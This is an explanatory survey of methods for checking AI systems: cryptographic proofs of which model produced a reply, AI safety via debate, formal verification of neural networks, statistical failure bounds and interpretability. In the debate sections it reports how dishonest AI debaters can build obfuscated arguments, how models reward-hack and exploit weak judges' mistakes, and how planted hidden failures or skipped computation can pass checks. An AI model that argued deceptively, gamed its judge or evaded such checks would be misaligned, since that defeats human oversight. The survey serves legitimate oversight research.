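| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | Yes |
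| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | No |

The times are not directly comparable because the GPUs and the claims being proved differ. Each proof in the FlashProve run checks only one generated token, while a Sable proof covers every token of the reply and where the reply ended. A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 141 MB and takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM's proof for a smaller Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, is 183 kB and takes 2.4 seconds to check.

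These short proofs depend on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions instead.

Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports taking 131 seconds to prove a 512-token challenge for a 13-billion-parameter model, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. A real training run processes far more text.

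### The difficulty with ordinary arithmetic

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the result can change with the order of additions. A proof needs one exact answer, so FlashProve and Sable prove the output of an integer version of the model, and a provider would have to serve that version to customers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. Sable also covers the random choices most services make when generating text, but FlashProve doesn't.

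The integer version is somewhat less accurate. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, adapts the sum-check protocol to sums that are only approximately correct. The more the prover's error exceeds the tolerance, the more likely the verifier is to detect it.

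*FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Song, 2026), describes a method that checks a random sample of an ordinary model's computation without changing the model. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation for every reply without being caught. Lowering that share to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make proving about 6.6 times as much work.

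### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve has two verifiers. Its developers proved in Lean that one of them accepts only claims covered by their soundness theorem. The other, written in C++, is faster and has no such proof, but it agreed with the Lean version in every test. A bug in the prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but such a bug could leak the weights. Sable doesn't hide the weights at all, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them.

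Even a valid proof shows only that a particular computation ran correctly. If a model replies that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the proof that the model wrote this will pass. If someone planted a hidden failure in the weights before the company published its commitment, proofs for replies that contain the failure will pass too. Song also excludes whether information from outside tools is true, so a model that received a wrong share price could repeat it in a reply with a valid proof.

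A proof that an answer is right has to be about the question. For example, the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 helps prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, no matter which model supplied the equation.

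## Debate between AI systems as a way to check answers

For many requests, such as summarizing a meeting fairly, the only test is whether a well-informed person would approve of the answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to extend that test to answers too complicated for a person to judge alone. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so if honest arguments usually win, the models should learn to argue honestly.

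Suppose someone asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to check how long the express service takes. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was enough to rebut her suggestion of Alaska.

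### Why one line of argument can be enough

In the following game, Alice claims that there is a value of x1 such that, for every value of x2, some value of x3 makes three clauses true: "x1 or x2", "x2 or x3", and "not x2 or not x3". Alice sets x1, Bob sets x2, and then Alice sets x3. She wins if all three clauses are true.

| Alice sets x1 | Bob sets x2 | Alice sets x3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
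| true | true | true | Bob |
| true | true | false | Alice |
| true | false | true | Alice |
| true | false | false | Bob |
| false | true | true | Bob |
| false | true | false | Alice |
| false | false | true | Bob |
| false | false | false | Bob |

Alice can always win by setting x1 to true and then giving x3 the opposite value to x2. The claim is therefore true, and if both sides play as well as possible, the judge sees Alice win. The judge reads one row and checks three clauses. With 50 variables, the table would have 2^50 rows, but the judge would still read only one. If the claim were false, Bob would have a strategy that always wins.

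Every problem in PSPACE translates into a game like this with a polynomial number of turns. Irving and colleagues conclude that for each such problem there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer under optimal play. The judge may not need to read the whole transcript, since according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), looking at a number of places proportional to log n is enough for inputs of size n.

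The sum-check protocol covers the same class of problems with a single prover, but it needs algebra. Its verifier had to evaluate a polynomial at (10, 7, 3), although the original question involved only 0s and 1s. A person can say whether a paragraph is misleading, but we can't evaluate that person's judgment at 10 as we can a polynomial. Theorists therefore model human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the theorem about debate still holds when everyone can consult an oracle, while IP = PSPACE does not. This is the main theoretical reason for adding a second debater.

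### What the guarantee assumes

In the top row of the table, Alice makes a mistake on her last turn and loses, so a judge who sees that game rejects a true claim. One line of argument is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their best moves.

The judge must also judge the final point correctly. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by what they already believe, so a judge might accept a false opening statement that matches their opinion, whatever the other side replies. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or giving more weight to people who prove better at judging.

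The proposal relies above all on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Chen and colleagues add that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and doubt that developers can count on either condition.

### Errors that neither side can find

There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. Bob asks how many lie below 500 and how many above. Her two answers must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong, and Bob disputes a wrong one. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues use this method for ranges far too large to count through.

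Bob can win only if he knows which half contains the error. For example, standard tests show that RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor in about a thousand rounds of halving.

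Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. They doubt that this example would cause trouble, because Bob might persuade the judge that a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. But in 2020 they reported the same problem in debates between people about physics questions, where honest arguments did not differ so obviously from dishonest ones.

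To build such an argument, a dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that it is true and supports the answer, then repeat. After enough repetitions, they have probably assumed something false that makes the argument work, without knowing which assumption is false. Random checks of a long argument will probably miss the error, so the honest debater can only say that each step might be wrong. A dishonest debater could also say this about a long argument that is correct.

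The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may use random numbers. In practice, this limits the judge to arguments that are short enough, or have enough redundancy, for the debaters to check. An expert can often be 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could follow step by step.

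### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out every step. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. To defend her claim about RSA-2048, Alice would have to rule out possible factors one by one, which would take more than 10^300 lines.

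Their theorem concerns problems that a computer can solve in T steps, some of which put a question of length l to a person. For each such problem there is a debate with these properties:

- The honest debater needs O(T log T) steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.
- The judge needs O(l log T) steps and consults a person a fixed number of times, however large T is.

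The debaters must also face cross-examination, in which each side can question separate copies of the other that cannot communicate with one another. A debater who makes a vague statement can't wait to see which meaning is most useful before choosing one, because a copy may already have given a different meaning.

A second theorem allows people's answers to vary. It requires that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability that the whole procedure returns "yes" changes by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The judge then needs O(K²) human answers. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out, saying that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters whether the study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%.

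The number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it can still be very large. In the protocol as written, settling one objection takes about 20 million answers even when K = 1. The version proved in Lean uses different constants. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T and the protocol saves no human effort.

Both theorems treat human judgment as the standard of truth and assume that the debaters can predict it. If most raters share a misconception about statistics, the debate reproduces that misconception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some kinds of questions. The theorems also cover only arguments that a person could have checked in full, given enough time.

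### Estimating where an error might be

Writing out every step loses one of debate's main attractions, that the debaters expand only the part of an argument they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores it by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward depends on the size of his error.

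Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob believes that exactly one of these claims is false but doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know either, she will probably pick a range without a factor, where Bob's figure is only 10 percentage points too low. If she then divides that range into ten smaller ones and picks again, his error falls to about one point. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

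A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument. If Alice presents 100 true steps, he can give each a 99% chance of being true while insisting that exactly one is false. Each probability is only one percentage point too low, but together they let him reject her conclusion.

To prevent this, the theorem requires a correct argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each answer to a subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 8 of 12 studies support a drug. To be certain of destroying that majority, Bob would have to give each supporting study a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100.

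The main theorem describes Alice's average reward when the argument has d levels of division and q subclaims at each:

- If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error. For questions of size n, he needs a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can consult Alice's strategy at each gate.

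Alice therefore earns more by answering more questions correctly, as long as η is small compared with 1/ρ^(d+1). The second part doesn't require stability, so a false argument can't win by being unstable, but as a result some true arguments lose.

These rewards can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096. Guaranteeing that she answers 95% of questions correctly requires an η of about 1/400,000, so the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of more than 100 billion. The proof also uses the true answers to construct Bob's strategy, so it doesn't provide a practical way to find one in training.

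According to the July 2026 version, an earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three additional authors found and fixed the mistake.

People judge only the small claims at the lowest level, and the theorem assumes their answers are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when those answers are imprecise, since nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on every answer being exactly right. They suggest checking mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for the rest, because a mathematical proof depends on every step.

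A single prover may be enough under a similar condition. Chen and colleagues study computations whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the human answers change. If the prover is limited to polynomial time, a verifier can check the result using a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε. This removes the need for an honest opponent, but the guarantee still does not cover brittle arguments, where changing a very small share of the answers can change the result.

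### Experiments on whether judges improve

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network that named the right digit 59.4% of the time after seeing six random pixels from an image. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The right digit beat every wrong one for 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the six-pixel result fell to 74.4%. The players searched thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge, so their play was fairly close to optimal, though the game was very simple.

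Later experiments used language models and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found gains from debate when only the debaters could read the passage. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting the evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains the same year on tasks such as mathematics and coding. These comparisons also made consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

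Elasky and colleagues let each model argue for its own answer. A stronger model solved a problem, a copy of it acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The last column of the table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. Macro-F1 is a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in points |
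|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant, and a simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer less often after the critic gave an opinion. With only five pairings, the experiment can't show which of these two differences matters more.

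Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the theory of debate, extra rounds expand the class of problems that debate can solve from the lower levels of the polynomial hierarchy to PSPACE. But Elasky and colleagues prompted existing models rather than training them to win debates, so their result is only weak evidence about optimal play.

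Judges also have more trouble as the gap in ability between them and the systems they judge grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this in 2025 with four games, including debate and a game about hidden flaws in code. They measured ability in Elo points, as in chess. For a given gap, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success rate fell in all four games as the systems became stronger.

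In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and its final accuracy was only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

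In another experiment, participants answered a question related to the one debated, and their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues count this as evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the p-value was 1.0, so the increase provides no statistical support for that claim.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. When similar judges discussed a case in a group, those in the minority abandoned an initially right answer more often than they corrected an initially wrong one. This is evidence against the idea that lies are harder to defend, but the pattern reversed in groups of dissimilar judges.

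None of these experiments with language models tests the newer theorems directly. The theorems concern what happens when both sides play well, but Carro's debaters, like Elasky's, were existing models that had not learned to win under the rules of the game. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still say the central empirical question is how to bring the main features of prover-estimator debate into training.

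Researchers have begun training models with simpler forms of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge decides. Carro and colleagues report what they call the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI judge's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward without doing the task properly. They also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

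## Verifying a trained neural network

A debate or a Lean proof settles one claim, but finding out whether a model will ever break a rule requires checking the model itself. The verifier is given a trained network, a set of inputs and a rule for the outputs. It has to prove that no input in the set produces an output that breaks the rule, or find an input that does.

A standard example is ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. A rule might be that the network must never advise a left turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The inputs can be any numbers within certain ranges, so testing cannot cover them all. For image classifiers, the usual rule is that the label must stay the same for every image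 that differs from a given photograph by no more than a small amount at each pixel.

### How a few units encode a clause

Most networks that verifiers handle consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

One such unit can test a clause of a 3-SAT formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" can be written as 1 − max(0, x2 − x1 − x3). This expression equals 0 when x1 is 0, x2 is 1 and x3 is 0, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and equals 1 for the other seven assignments. For a formula with 200 clauses, a network can use one unit per clause and add up the results. The total is 200 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

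However, the network's inputs can also be fractions. If every variable is 1/2, every clause scores 1, and even an unsatisfiable formula appears to have a solution. To exclude fractions, the network needs two more units for each variable x, which compute max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2. This is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. For a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, the verifier then checks the rule that the clause scores never add up to 200 while all of these extra checks equal 0. Any input that breaks the rule is a satisfying assignment, so a fast method for finding violations would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The network for this formula needs 300 ReLU units, as many as each ACAS Xu network has.

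In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called *Reluplex*, tried it on ACAS Xu, and claimed that the problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the claim but found mistakes in both halves of the proof. The original check for fractions accepted every value between 0 and 1, so it excluded nothing. The version above is Sälzer and Lange's correction.

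Katz and colleagues' other mistake was to use the input that breaks the rule as the certificate without showing that its numbers are always short enough to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are active, meaning that their totals are positive. Once the list is fixed, every unit is either an ordinary sum or 0, so only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a computer can solve those in polynomial time. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, they also proved the missing limit on the size of the input.

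Deciding whether some input makes a network break a given rule is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the verifier can check every combination of active and inactive units. Twenty units have about a million combinations, but 300 units have about 2 × 10^90. Deciding the opposite claim, that no input breaks the rule, is in coNP.

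### Splitting cases and bounding outputs

A verifier is complete if it always reaches the right answer given enough time. A verifier that checked every possible set of active units would be complete but far too slow, so practical verifiers first calculate bounds on each unit's output.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output equal to their sum. The rule to check is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden unit can reach 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately can show only that the output is at most 2, which neither proves the rule nor reveals a violation. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. The output is at most 1 in both cases,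 so the rule holds.

A tighter bound makes the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two linear bounds, x cancels, which shows that the units' sum is at most 1. Linear bounds take more work to compute than a separate range for each unit, but they preserve the information that the two units cannot both be large.

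Computing bounds without splitting is fast and never approves a network that breaks the rule, but it often gives no answer. Each split tightens the bounds but can double the number of cases. A unit that is active for every input in the set, or for none, needs no split. The best verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, compute linear bounds on GPUs, adjust their slopes to tighten them, and split only the cases that are still undecided. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, adds conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind most SAT solvers.

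As with SAT, the difficulty depends on how the problem is written. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by increasing the number of units that are active for some inputs and inactive for others.

### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete every year on a common set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the rule in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

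| Network | Parameters | Rule | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Same class for every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Limits on the advice for given ranges of inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
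| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 of 18 |

Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days or did not finish, but in 2026 three programs solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 has more than 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every problem on it. Part of the difference is that the α,β-CROWN team designed the transformer problems and left out those that a simpler method could easily verify. Transformers also use more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, including the softmax step that sets how much attention each part of the input gets.

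Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. In one set of classifiers trained this way on small photographs, a version trained to withstand changes of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would keep the correct label under any change of that size. For the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six classifiers, the verifier still left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

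A verifier's answer also needs checking. When a program reports a violation, the organisers run the network on the input it supplies. When a program reports that no violation exists, the organisers have no certificate to check, so they penalise the program only if a rival finds a valid violation. For example, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than any other entrant. The designers of those problems had removed nearly all images with known violations, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems, which is a reason to wait for confirmation of its 200 proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs for "no violation" answers, as the SAT Competition does.

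Rounding also makes verification difficult, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running a real network rounds at every step. An input close to the limit may therefore break the rule on one computer and obey it on another.

The competition also shows how much a verifier adds to a simple search for failures, which works well for accidental failures but badly for hidden ones. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, repeatedly changes an input to bring the network closer to breaking the rule, then calculates bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, not far below the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs. One group of 60 problems includes networks whose designers hid violations from this kind of search. SuperSimple found none of the hidden violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with the AI programming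 tool Claude Code, found 39 and came second overall.

Current methods cannot yet verify a whole language model. Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the FlashProve tests, has about 400 billion parameters, roughly 2,900 times as many as VGGNet-16. Current methods cannot fully verify even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, although it has only 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds for the attention step in the first two layers of that version, and in one layer of a larger one.

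The number of possible inputs is also an obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers needs, in the worst case, about as many runs as there are possible inputs. Verification becomes feasible only if the inputs have structure that lets the verifier treat many of them at once.

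The sentence classifiers in the competition show one way to provide such structure. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that takes this list as input. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box that contained all of their lists. One task was to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Of the 1,080 boxes, 418 were safe and 662 contained a violation. But a box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a violation may be one that no user could cause. The check also doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box.

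### How much random testing can guarantee

A company that cannot prove anything about its model can still test it on random inputs. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) for small p. This is about 5% when p is 3/N, so if the model passes all N tests, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. That limit is 1% after 300 passed tests and one in a million after about 3 million, regardless of the model's size.

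*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact formula that, at 95% confidence, allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. This raises the limit after N successes to about 3.7/N.

These limits apply only to the distribution the tests came from. Testing a model on three million requests from ordinary customers reveals little about how it handles requests from people trying to make it fail. Small changes in how the model runs can also matter. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to the same prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

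Testing also depends on recognising failures. If an automated judge misses half of them, 3 million tests without a reported failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of two in a million instead of one in a million. Even one in a million may be too high, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate.

### Estimating rarer failures

Importance sampling can estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary testing to measure. The tester draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then reduces each failure's weight in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in ten attempts and the original gives it once in a billion, each occurrence counts as one hundred-millionth of a failure. Nazeri and colleagues describe work by Angell and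 colleagues that samples from unsafe versions of language models, and a method by Zhao and colleagues that uses a trained predictor of harm to guide the sampling. Others, including Wu and Hilton, estimate the chance of failure over prompts from a dataset.

These methods can need far fewer samples than ordinary testing, but Nazeri and colleagues object that the resulting estimates come without guarantees. For instance, if the altered model rarely produces one type of failure, the tester may never see it, and the estimate will then be too low.

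Their own method gives a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree. Suppose the model gives one first token a probability of 1 in 100 and then a certain second token a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the two tokens together already count as harmful, and nothing the model adds can make them harmless, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 1 in 100,000. Someone who tests the model by sampling answers would need about 100,000 samples on average to see those two tokens once. A program that explores the tree can calculate their probability as soon as it reaches them.

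The tree is too large to explore fully, so the program has to select which branches to search. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal state during harmful and harmless answers, and use the average difference to steer the search towards harmful branches. If the steering works badly, the program finds fewer of them, but the limit is still valid because the program adds up the probabilities that the original model assigns. The method can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe, since the program may have missed harmful branches.

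### Explaining a network instead of testing it

Another approach is to understand how a network works and use that to predict what it will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on some task. For example, if the circuit for approving loans never used an applicant's address, a bank would have reason to trust decisions it had not tested.

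Finding the smallest such circuit can be as hard as verification. A network with 100 units has 2^100 subsets of units, and the smallest one that works need not resemble the second smallest. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham formalised many versions of the problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They proved that many are intractable in the worst case and several remain so even when an approximate answer is enough. Some less ambitious questions have efficient algorithms.

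*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty to requiring the circuit to be as small as possible. Its method only involves finding individual components that a researcher can remove without changing what the network does. Testing 100 components one at a time takes 100 tests, but these tests can miss components that back each other up, where removing either one changes nothing but removing both changes a great deal.

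An explanation must also describe the model accurately. Researchers often train an interpretable stand-in for part of a large language model's computation. Only a few of the stand-in's features are active for each input, and each feature has a readable label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a request about cultivating a pathogen. The strongest features concerned pathogens for the original request, but workplace culture after a slight rewording. An auditor who relied on the labels would have let the reworded request through.

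Ladner and Althoff measured this effect in five families of small models. They took the 20 strongest features before and after a rewording and divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. In one type of stand-in for GPT-2, swapping a single word for a synonym could reduce this overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, and rewording the whole sentence could reduce it to 0.05. The other stand-ins did better, but none stayed above 0.38 after a full rewording. Part of the change may come from the models, since GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word swaps.

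Ladner and Althoff used a neural-network verifier to bound how far a stand-in's output could differ from the output it was meant to reproduce, for every input in a region around a sentence. The bound was larger in GPT-2's later layers. Direct searches also found large differences there, so looseness in the bound was not the only cause. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's results cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to survive a rewording. They had to verify each layer separately, with a region built from sample inputs, because the verifier could not follow a region through the whole model.

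The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has asked when a good explanation must exist. Its paper *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025) presents a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logical circuits that never give two inputs the same output. Suppose such a circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and consider the rule that no input ending in n zeros may produce an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a circuit that behaved randomly would break the rule on about one in 1,024 of them, or about 1,000 times. The chance that it never broke the rule would be about 10^-445. If a circuit obeys the rule anyway, something in its structure almost certainly makes it do so.

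According to the conjecture, this structure always has a short description that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time checker with two properties:

- For every circuit that obeys the rule, some explanation of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

The second condition is much weaker than soundness, because the checker may accept some circuits that break the rule, as long as the ones it wrongly accepts are rare among random circuits. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would follow, because every circuit that obeys the rule would have a short proof that it does. Refuting the conjecture would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, and so that P and NP differ.

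If the conjecture is true, there is a short explanation whenever such a circuit has no failures, even where no short proof exists. The Center hopes to find similar explanations for trained networks and use them to estimate the chance of failures that sampling would miss. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) brings the question closer to AI by using wide neural networks as the random case. But the conjecture implies only that an explanation exists, and finding it could still take exponential time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours escape every efficient inspection or filter.

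## Theorems that say alignment is intractable

Since 2025, several researchers have used the difficulty of checking programs and networks to argue that alignment, making an AI system act as people intend, is intractable or even impossible. To prove anything, each has to replace "act as people intend" with a mathematical definition, and the results depend heavily on the definition chosen.

Four questions help in judging such a theorem. Does it apply only to the hardest cases? Does it cover systems that engineers designed to be easy to verify? Would it also apply to human institutions, which people trust without a proof? And if it counts safe systems, can we infer anything from the count about the systems that training finds?

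### Rice's theorem and general alignment checkers

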